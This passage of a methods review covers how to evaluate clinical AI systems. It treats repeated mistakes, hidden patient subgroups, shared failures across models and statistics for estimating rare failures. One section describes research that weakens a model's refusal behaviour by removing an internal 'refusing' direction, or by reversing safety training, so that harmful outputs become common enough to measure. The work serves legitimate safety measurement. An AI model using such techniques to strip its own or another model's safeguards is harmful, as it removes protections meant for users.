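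The clinical mistakes came from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues' *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). They simulated conversations between one model acting as a patient and another acting as a doctor, used model graders to identify the doctor's mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short scenario. They kept a scenario if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake, which happened for 3,390 of 7,010. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes. A model grader then scored 12 models on the confirmed set. GPT-5.2 did best, with 53% correct, and Mistral Large did worst, with 13%.

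Mancoridis and Hitzig compared self-consistency with the rate of reproduced mistakes across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, adjusting for accuracy on exam questions. Going from chance-level to perfect self-consistency was associated with about three times the odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036). But the association almost disappeared when they compared concepts within the same model (p = 0.66), so a model's self-consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would reproduce mistakes on that concept.

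The evidence comes from differences between ten models, which is a small sample however many concepts the researchers tested. Any other difference between the models could explain the result. Adjusting for exam scores does little to rule out a difference in general ability, because those scores averaged 90% and left little room to separate strong models from weak ones. The mistake rates of two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also partly a result of how the researchers selected scenarios, because at least one of those two had failed each scenario.

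The association was also substantially weaker without one test, which measures whether a model approves its own answer when the supporting reasoning is incomplete. A model that readily approves incomplete reasoning might also give patients incomplete advice, and many of the confirmed mistakes involve missing warnings or follow-up steps. That would be a useful finding, but narrower than a general conflict between consistency and safety. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate self-consistency from a tendency to answer yes, and that their analysis does not establish cause.

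The study gives hospitals a reason not to base their choice of product on whether it approves its own work. But it provides no evidence on whether models with more repeatable outputs make more clinical mistakes. Testing that would require running each of the 211 scenarios several times on many more models, and including scenarios that weren't chosen because a particular model failed them.

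## Finding the kinds of patient on which errors repeat

Repeated runs identify the cases on which a system keeps failing, but a hospital can do little with that list unless it knows what the patients have in common. It can then avoid using the system for similar patients or ask the vendor to fix the fault. Clinicians can name the groups of patients that worry them before the test, and the evaluator then calculates a failure rate for each group. Alternatively, the evaluator can search the results for groups with unusually many failures and ask clinicians what the patients in each group share.

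### Strata named in advance

Clinicians often know where a system is likely to go wrong, for example in patients with kidney failure, pregnant women or people taking fifteen medicines. Naming these groups before testing lets the evaluator collect enough cases from each. A high failure rate in one of five groups chosen beforehand is also less likely to be a fluke than a high rate in the worst of several hundred.

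The number of strata grows quickly when features combine. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, so a test of 3,000 patients would average about three patients per combination. The evaluator can examine each feature alone and add only the combinations that clinicians consider dangerous.

This approach also misses any group that nobody thought of or that the records don't identify. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

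### Hidden stratification

Much of the concern about unrecorded groups comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). In the paper, a dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and a model can do well on the common ones while missing the rest.

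Their most striking example was a program for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the film. A radiologist who reviewed the program's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax film in the test set and found that 80% showed a drain.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen film with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The program had apparently learned to rely partly on the drain. Most patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so the program did worse on the patients who needed it most.

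A second program, for hip fractures, had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone).

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly, as they did for the hip fractures. In error auditing, a clinician reads through the errors looking for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. Auditing takes less labelling, but it depends on one person noticing the pattern and can easily miss a rare group. In algorithmic measurement, a program searches for groups first, and clinicians then examine the ones it finds.

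### A search procedure, step by step

Computer scientists call a group of cases with a shared attribute a slice, and they call the automatic search for slices with many errors slice discovery. The search has to compare failures with successes, because if most failures involve patients over 70, that may only mean that most patients are over 70.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple procedure that does this:

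1. Take all the test cases with the same correct label, such as all films showing a pneumothorax.
2. For each film, record the list of numbers that the neural network computes just before its final answer. Films that the network processes similarly have similar lists.
3. Divide the films into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres among the lists, assigns each film to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its films, and repeats until the assignments settle. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
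4. For each k, calculate the error rate in every cluster of more than 100 films, and keep the two clusters whose error rates differ most.
5. Of the four resulting pairs, choose the one whose centres are farthest apart.
6. Have a clinician compare the films in the high-error and low-error clusters and try to name the difference.

Among the pneumothorax films, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed this difference quickly. The same procedure was of little use on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The researchers already knew that the model performed differently on films with metal hardware, but hardware appeared in similar shares of the two clusters (29% and 26%).

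*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a later method, is meant to describe the groups as well as find them. It starts with a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space. It then clusters cases using their position in that space, the classifier's prediction and the correct label together, so each cluster tends to contain similar cases with similar errors. To describe each cluster, it searches for the phrase closest to it in the same space.

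Domino was tested on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak group. The groups were weak because they were rare in the training data, their labels were often wrong, or the classifier had learned a misleading association like the one with the drains. Domino found the known group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no such group exists.

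The search can only separate cases that differ in the numbers it examines. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image. If that variation still causes errors, the network's features may not show it. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that the number of clusters strongly affects the quality of the groups, yet researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

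Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but evaluators can adapt it to written records. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a family of methods that tag each case with attributes, then search for combinations associated with poor performance. For medication reviews, the tags could include each drug, diagnosis and recent change in treatment. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to decide what to retest after a change to a system built on a language model. If the evaluator has run each case several times, the share of failed runs is a better input to the search than a single verdict, because a sporadic failure then counts for less.

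### Kidney disease where the guideline ends

*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one stratum named in advance can reveal. The researchers wrote 100 synthetic vignettes of patients with chronic kidney disease. Kidney-protecting drugs were missing from the prescriptions in 75 vignettes, with 105 omissions in total, and the other 25 had none. Four language models each reviewed every vignette three times to identify the missing drugs.

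One of the drug classes was renin-angiotensin system inhibitors, blood pressure drugs that also slow kidney damage. The international KDIGO guideline recommends starting them in suitable patients whose estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is at least 15, but makes no recommendation about starting them below that. The researchers created a boundary group of 20 patients below 15 and counted the drug as missing unless the vignette recorded a reason against it. This rule was their own, and they did not tell the models about it.

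| Model | Omissions found, all 105 | Omissions found outside the boundary group (85) | Followed the rule, not on dialysis (11) | Followed the rule, on dialysis (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 98.8% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 96.5% | 2 | 0 |

Every model found at least 96.5% of the omissions outside the boundary group. Within that group, Grok followed the study's rule 85% of the time, GPT-5.4 55%, and the other two models 10%. The group's 20 patients accounted for nearly all the difference in the overall scores.

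Yeh and colleagues warn against treating lower adherence to the guideline as lower safety. The guideline doesn't define a right answer for these patients, and the models gave a reason in all 48 cases where they did not suggest the drug. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for all patients except those on dialysis. Its stated reason was that slowing kidney damage is no longer the aim once dialysis has begun. The researchers consider this defensible. Gemini and DeepSeek also omitted the drug for most patients who were not on dialysis, usually citing high potassium or the risk of acute kidney injury.

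A cluster of apparent errors can therefore be a sign that the reference standard is flawed. Before calling the cluster a systematic failure, the evaluator should ask whether clinicians would agree that the outputs are wrong. Even if they would not, a hospital has good reason to want to know that two products would give different outputs for its dialysis patients.

The prompt included the main eligibility thresholds for the other two drug classes, so the high scores on those classes mostly reflect the models' ability to apply stated rules to tidy vignettes. The share of cases in which all three runs identified the same missing drug classes ranged from 60% for DeepSeek to 89% for Grok.

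### Two scenarios behind most of a failure rate

Failures can also concentrate in particular questions. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested how models answer caregivers' questions about children's vision problems and ADHD. These are easy to confuse because a child who can't see well may seem inattentive. The researchers screened ten model families and selected the best four for clinical testing. Two clinicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and a third settled disagreements.

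In the stage with standardised questions, 477 of 480 responses recommended the correct next step, but 8 had a safety failure. At least 5 of those 8 therefore recommended the correct next step and were still unsafe. In a later stage with more complex scenarios, 13 of 360 responses had a safety failure. Nine of these came from the 120 responses to prompts designed to invite risk, such as a parent's plan to change a child's medication.

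All 8 failures in the earlier stage came from two clusters of related questions, and all 13 in the later stage came from two base scenarios. If the researchers had happened to leave those out, they would have found no safety failures. Because the failures are clustered, the 480 responses provide much less information about new questions than 480 unrelated cases would, as the design effect implies. If scenarios fail independently, finding two failing scenarios is compatible with an expected count of about 0.2 to 7 in another set of the same size.

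Yesil reports that there were too few failing clusters to compare the models reliably. The failure rates of the two stages can't be compared either, because the study did not establish that the scoring was equivalent. The concentration of failures is still useful to a developer, who can examine four kinds of question closely instead of treating the 21 failures as unrelated.

### When several models fail on the same patient

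A hospital can use a second model to catch such errors only if that model tends to fail on different patients. *ClinEdge* gives reason to doubt that it will. Doctors chose the paper's 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, because each had a feature they expected to mislead a model. Seven systems answered each case once. The best passed 8, and all seven failed on the same 11.

The 11 shared failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each system failed about four fifths of the cases. Multiplying the seven failure rates together shows that all seven systems would have failed about six of the same cases even if their failures had been unrelated. On average, two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of cases, against 66.8% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.23. This kappa probably understates models' tendency to fail on the same cases in ordinary use, because the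 test left out easy cases on which they would all succeed.

The stronger evidence, reported earlier, is that at least five of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on 7 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. But the researchers took several of the wrong options from answers the systems had given when no options were available, so the options included mistakes these systems were already known to make. The researchers may also sell evaluations on the unpublished cases, which gives them a commercial interest in a difficult benchmark.

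*ClinEdge* used one run per case, so it cannot distinguish systematic failures from sporadic ones. Six scenarios appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions, and the verdict changed between formats in 16 of 42 comparisons. *ClinEdge* attributes these changes to the format, but repeating the same question might also have changed some of the verdicts.

How much a second model helps depends on how closely its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose both models fail on 5% of cases, and let r be the correlation between their failures. The share of the first model's failures on which the second also fails is

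0.05 + 0.95r.

If the two models' failures are unrelated, the second model will fail on 5% of the cases the first one fails on. An older paper, *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.58 between pairs of models. If failures in clinical use were correlated to the same degree, the second model would fail on 42% to 60% of those cases.

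Comparing two models' answers can still expose a shared failure if the models make different mistakes. In one *ClinEdge* case, a woman had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, so comparing one from each group would have flagged the case. In a pelvic fracture case, five of the seven systems chose the same operation, which was more extensive than the patient needed. Comparing any two of those five would have missed the error.

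A hospital considering this safeguard should therefore collect failures of its main system that clinicians have confirmed, run the second model on the same cases, and count how often the two answers differ. It should also count disagreements on cases that the main system got right, since staff must resolve those too.

### One failure rate, two error profiles

Models can also share a weakness when each model's failures look sporadic. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital, running each model three times on each case. Two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, and a response counted as dangerous if their average score was 2 or lower on any of these. Of the 324 model-case pairs, 34 produced at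 least one dangerous response, and 31 of those did so in only one or two of the three runs.

Liu and colleagues call these 31 failures stochastic, but three runs cannot establish that. A case with p(x) = 0.5 would produce a dangerous answer in one or two of three runs 75% of the time. The pattern across models also suggests that the failures are less random. One patient was a 76-year-old man who seemed to be having a stroke but had different blood pressures in his two arms, a sign that the wall of his aorta had torn. Drugs that prevent clotting can kill a patient with this condition.

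Two models gave dangerous advice on all three runs about the man whose aortic tear resembled a stroke, and three others did so on one run each. He therefore accounted for at least 9 of the study's 44 dangerous responses. An evaluator who looked at one model at a time might have dismissed a single bad run as chance. Because five models failed on this case, the obvious next step is to write more vignettes of aortic tears that resemble strokes and run each one many times.

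The study also compares kinds of error. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, had the same overall failure rate of 7.6%, or 13 failures in 171 evaluations. (Here a score of 3 or lower counted as a failure.) Liu and colleagues report that the two nevertheless had distinct weaknesses:

| Type of case | Gemini 3 Pro (95% interval) | DeepSeek R1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 4 of 66, 6.1% (2.4% to 14.6%) | 6 of 66, 9.1% (4.2% to 18.4%) |
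| Misleading first findings | 7 of 72, 9.7% (4.8% to 18.7%) | 5 of 72, 6.9% (3.0% to 15.2%) |
| Harm caused by treatment | 2 of 33, 6.1% (1.7% to 19.6%) | 2 of 33, 6.1% (1.7% to 19.6%) |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so they do not support the contrast. The whole difference is two responses in each of two rows. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.75 for each row, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 75% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test treats three runs of the same case as independent. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 6.1% and 9.1% would require about 1,200 independent evaluations per model.

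Comparing models this way still makes sense, because models with equal failure rates can have different weaknesses. But this table is not enough reason for a hospital to send cases of rare disease to Gemini and cases with misleading presentations to DeepSeek.

### Testing a suspected group on fresh cases

The same problem becomes worse when an evaluator examines many groups and reports the most alarming one. Suppose a system fails on 5% of patients of every kind, and the evaluator divides 2,000 patients into 50 groups of 40, with an average of two expected failures per group. Each group has a 4.8% chance of five or more failures, so two or three of the 50 will probably look bad, and the chance that at least one will is 91%. The worst group has about a 50% chance of showing a failure rate of 15% or more, three times the true rate.

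A stricter threshold reduces these false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of groups, giving 0.1% here, so a group would need at least eight failures in 40. But a stricter threshold also misses more real discoveries, and a group with a true failure rate of 20% would reach this one only 56% of the time.

Collecting new cases usually works better. The evaluator can flag any group of patients with five or more failures, then test the system on 60 new patients of the same kind. Eight or more failures among them confirm that errors repeat in that group.

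| True failure rate in the group | Confirmed by the strict threshold | Confirmed by suspicion, then 60 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same as everyone else) | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% |

With two or three wrongly suspected groups and perhaps one that really is worse, the second stage would take about 200 additional cases. Both rules seldom confirm a group that is no worse than the others, but collecting new cases finds far more of the groups that are worse.

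The evaluator must define each group before drawing the new cases. If clustering produced the group, the evaluator can save the cluster centres and assign new patients to them. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly find groups in one part of the data and apply them to another. A clinician's description, such as "pneumothorax without a chest drain", is usually more useful because staff can apply it at the bedside. The description may not match the cluster exactly, so the new test should use the description that staff will follow.

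The group's published failure rate should come only from the new cases. The original rate is probably too high, because the evaluator chose the group for having many failures. The new cases also have to describe new patients, because rewording the original vignettes would mainly show that the system still fails on the same patients.

Some patterns are so strong that this caution hardly changes the conclusion. Yeh and colleagues examined dialysis patients separately only after seeing their results. But GPT-5.4 departed from the rule for nine of the 20 boundary patients, and those were exactly the nine on dialysis. If the departures had fallen at random, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 167,960, so even a search through a thousand possible splits would rarely produce one by luck.

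### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

A review of failures may find several patterns and still miss others. Good-Turing estimation, which scientists also use to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet observed, gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Let N be the number of failures reviewed and N₁ the number that are the only one of their kind. The probability that the next failure is of a new kind is approximately

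N₁ / N.

If 12 of 60 reviewed failures are each the only one of their kind, the next failure has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind. This estimate comes from treating each of the 60 failures in turn as if it were the next one and comparing it with the other 59. Twelve match none of the others, which gives 12/60.

The estimate is imprecise in a sample this small. If six other kinds each appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 35%. It is also a share of failures, not of patients. If the system fails on 2% of outputs, failures of unseen kinds would occur on about 0.4% of outputs, or 1 in 250. The formula cannot show whether those failures belong to one fairly common kind or a hundred rare ones, or how severe they are.

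The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the failures. The 178 failures in the NHS medication study fall into five broad groups of at least 23 each, so no kind has only one failure and the estimate is zero. Dividing them by drug and type of mistake would probably leave many kinds with only one failure. *ClinEdge* lists 18 kinds of failure and states that each appeared in more than one response, which would also give zero. That zero would be an artefact if the researchers merged or left out one-off errors. Reviewers should set their coding rules before counting and keep every one-off failure in the list. The most useful level of detail is usually one where all failures of the same kind would need the same remedy.

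The failures must also come from a random sample of the patients on whom the hospital will use the system. An adversarial search tends to find the same weaknesses repeatedly, which makes unseen kinds of failure look rarer than they are. Running ten versions of each vignette has the same effect, because one fault can appear ten times. When vignettes have several versions, the evaluator can count each kind of failure once per original vignette before applying the formula.

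## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

An evaluator who samples at random needs about 100/μ cases to estimate a failure rate μ with a standard error of 10% of μ, or 200,000 cases if the system fails 1 time in 2,000. A smaller test may find no failures, and then the rule of three gives only an upper bound. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, has the same limit because it also samples at random.

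Engineers and physicists reduce the number of samples they need by sampling where failures are likely and then correcting the result. Researchers have recently adapted several of these methods to language models.

### Taking half the sample from one stratum

Suppose 0.1% of a hospital's patients take a certain drug combination, and the system fails on half of those patients and no one else. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. A random sample of 10,000 patients would contain about 5 failures, and the standard error would be 45% of the estimate.

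An evaluator who suspects this combination can instead test 1,000 patients, 500 from the stratum and 500 from everyone else. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the hospital's patients divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 in the stratum and 0.999/0.5, or about 2, outside it. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by 1,000. About 250 patients in the stratum would fail, giving 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005. The standard error is 0.001 × √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 4.5% of the estimate.

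This is importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing case x from the real population, Q(x) the probability of drawing it in the test, and f a result that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For N cases drawn from Q, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

It is correct on average as long as Q gives every case that can fail some chance of selection.

The small standard error, however, assumes that the system never fails outside the stratum. Importance sampling is precise only for the groups it samples heavily, and a single failure among the other 500 patients would add 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, raising the estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%. Suppose the system also fails half the time in a second stratum of the same size, which nobody has identified. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. About 78% of such tests would find no failure outside the first stratum and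 give an estimate of roughly 0.05%, with the same small standard error. The others would give an estimate of 0.25% or more. The average over many tests would be right, but no single test would come close to the true rate.

| | 10,000 random patients | 1,000 patients, 500 from the stratum | 10,000 patients, 500 from the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 5 | 250 | 250 |
| Standard error, as a share of the estimate | 45% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
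| 95% upper bound on the failure rate outside the stratum | 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The design in the last column is the best one for an evaluator who can test 10,000 cases, because it measures the suspected group precisely and still checks everyone else about as thoroughly as random sampling would.

### Sampling outputs from a failure-prone model

The same weighting works for a single case whose outputs vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request, which is p(x) for that request. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the original model writes output y for case x, Q(y|x) the probability that the altered model writes it, and h(y) the grader's verdict, 1 for a failure and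 0 otherwise. For k outputs from the altered model,

p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ|x)/Q(yᵢ|x).

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it generates, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output.

Suppose the original model writes a particular tenfold overdose on 1 run in 10,000, and the altered model writes it on 1 run in 5. Each overdose then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs, the altered model would produce about 100 overdoses, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision.

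Actual savings are much smaller, partly because a model can express the same error in many ways, each with a different weight. The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), an overview of the field, notes that a single sample from this ideal distribution would give the exact probability of failure. But constructing the distribution requires knowing that probability, and good approximations are hard to build when many quantities vary at once, as they do in a long answer.

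Angell and colleagues approximate the ideal as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. Remove part of this direction while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by letting the altered model write only the start of each answer.
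4. Try different combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests, and keep the one that best matches the original model's failures.
5. Sample 1,000 outputs per request from the altered model, grade them and apply the weights.

The method was tested on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct runs per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests on which the direct runs had found no failures, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures. The method also worked on 20 leading questions designed to make a model invent facts, a failure closer to a clinical error than complying with a harmful request.

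In the direct runs, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer. After 10,000 random outputs per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The 74.0% result shows that a single safe answer is weak evidence about what the model will do over thousands of runs. It is not the probability that a user would receive a harmful answer. A request with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 runs. Even if the model never failed, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable outputs would have the same chance of recording at least one failure in those runs.

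An estimate of p(x) also applies only to the exact wording of x. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A clinical evaluator would therefore need to estimate p(x) for several descriptions of the same patient.

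### When the altered model makes different mistakes

The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this on security flaws in computer code. They made a model fail more often by reversing the changes that safety training had made to its word probabilities. Reweighting worked well on short expressions, which could fail in essentially one way, but its estimates were sometimes far off on longer functions, which could fail in several ways. In one task, none of the faulty programs written by the original model appeared among the altered model's failures. The estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.0% of that rate. The interval was narrow because it reflected only the kinds of failure the altered model had produced.

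Reichherzer and colleagues did not test the steered models that Angell and colleagues used, which may cover more kinds of failure. Their own method avoids the weights. It measures the failure rate at a setting where failures are common, then extrapolates back to the original model:

ln P(α) ≈ ln P(α*) + (α − α*) × s.

Here α is how far the safety training has been reversed, α* is the value of α used for the measurement, and s is the slope, calculated from the word probabilities of the sampled failures. For 37 of 41 test targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, with true rates as low as a few in 100,000. The experiments covered only short programs from one small model, and the method needs versions of the model from before and after safety training, which usually only the developer has.

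*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Angell and colleagues with 1,024 samples on three harmful requests. Averaged over five repeats, the estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Direct samples of the same size would have had standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%. The problem was the altered model, which failed less often than the original on two of the three requests. The test mainly shows that the method can do worse than direct sampling if the altered model is poorly tuned.

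Liu, Didier and colleagues propose an alternative, Weighted Ensemble, which samples only from the original model. It pauses at several points while the model is writing and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the rare groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the common groups. The copies share the weight of the answers they replace, so the estimate remains unbiased. The method's errors on the same three requests were 14% to 26%.

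Weighted Ensemble has another advantage when the definition of failure changes. In a test on toxic stories, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, then reused the samples they already had. Estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues were up to 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Weighted Ensemble's errors stayed below 3% when it used the model's internal activity to guide the early grouping. A hospital that used Angell's method to count only severe errors, then added moderate ones, would have the same problem and might have to sample again.

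### Learning which cases to test

If failures are concentrated in certain cases, the evaluator can search for those cases instead of changing the model. The cross-entropy method does this by repeatedly adjusting Q, the distribution the test cases are drawn from. Kim and colleagues applied it to their arithmetic problems, each of which had about 100,000 versions. The sugar-and-water problem had concentrated failures, as did two other pairings of a model with a problem, where a single number in the question accounted for 82% of failures in one and 81% in the other.

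Their procedure, put in terms of patients, would be:

1. Describe each case by a list of features, such as age group, kidney function and each medicine. Start with Q equal to P, the real population.
2. Draw cases from Q, run the system and keep the failures.
3. Calculate how common each feature value is among the failures, weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x).
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares.
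5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Mix the final Q with some of P, so that every case keeps a reasonable chance of selection. Then estimate the failure rate with the importance sampling formula.

Suppose 1% of patients are on dialysis and they account for 80% of failures. Their share of Q would be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 1% = 8.9% after the first round, about 16% after the second and 52% after the tenth. The weights correct for this oversampling. Without them, dialysis patients would make up about 97% of the failures counted in the second round, and the search would soon include too few of the patients who account for the other fifth of failures.

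Step 6 also limits how much a failure in an unsearched group can move the estimate, although the effect can still be large. If a tenth of the final test distribution comes from P, no failure can have a weight above 10.

The largest reduction in sample size was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, taking the majority answer from 16 runs. Random sampling would have needed 156 times as many cases to get an equally narrow confidence interval. With a majority of four runs on the same problem, it would have needed only 1.06 times as many. Voting removes sporadic failures and leaves systematic ones, which are the only ones this search can find. Most of the other reductions were above a factor of 2, but there was almost none where failures were more common and spread out. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on single answers, which is how most clinical systems are used.

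The search also can't improve Q until it finds some failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) makes the same point about testing vehicles and aircraft. In the hospital example with a failure rate of 0.05%, a first round of 1,000 random patients would find no failures 61% of the time, leaving Q unchanged. Ten rounds would take 10,000 cases, as many as the direct sample they were meant to replace. Starting with groups that clinicians already suspect would probably reduce the number of cases needed more than any refinement of the algorithm would.

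Patients' features are related, unlike those of the arithmetic problems, so multiplying the share of each feature does not give the probability of a real patient. A hospital can avoid this by drawing from its own records. In a database of 200,000 patients, P(x) is 1/200,000 for every patient. The evaluator can give each patient any chance of selection, based on their coded diagnoses and prescriptions, and the weights will be exact.

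### Working up through levels of severity

Subset simulation, developed by engineers, reaches a rare event through a series of less severe ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with Fₘ the failure of interest. The probability of that failure is

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(Fₘ|Fₘ₋₁).

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this in a system called RareTrap:

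1. Generate 1,000 random prompts, run the model on each and score the severity of the outputs.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe outputs. The lowest score among them becomes the next threshold.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts. Keep a change only if the new output is still above the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the outputs reach the target severity.
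5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of outputs in the last set that reach the target.

They applied the method to wasteful outputs, meaning very long or very repetitive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens (words or word fragments), with a target of 20,000. About 33.5% of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. The same number of direct samples would have produced only one or two outputs that long. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can be used on commercial systems.

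But the 1 in 3,000 refers to prompts that RareTrap generates, not to prompts that people write. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second language model, the surrogate. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and so changes the estimated probability. Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but on only 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four configurations, and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

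A clinical version would have to start from real patients and make small, plausible changes to them, such as slightly lower kidney function. It would also need a severity score with many levels, because with the usual five grades of harm, hundreds of outputs would have the same grade and there would be no clear worst tenth. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that such ties can bias their estimates. For dosing errors, the ratio of the recommended dose to the correct one might be a suitable score. A slightly less severe version of a missed diagnosis is harder to define, and a search that moves from milder errors to worse ones could miss a severe failure that has no milder errors leading up to it.

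### Estimates of zero

Other researchers test such estimators on problems where the true answer is known. In low-probability estimation, a model receives text from a specified distribution, and the task is to estimate how often it will output one particular next word. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using models with one to four layers.

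Importance sampling over the input text often found no example of the event and so estimated its probability as zero. A second method recombines parts of the model's internal activity, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. It avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate, because it treats the parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies a version of nested events to the internal activity, had less bias than the second method but depends on an assumed distribution for that activity.

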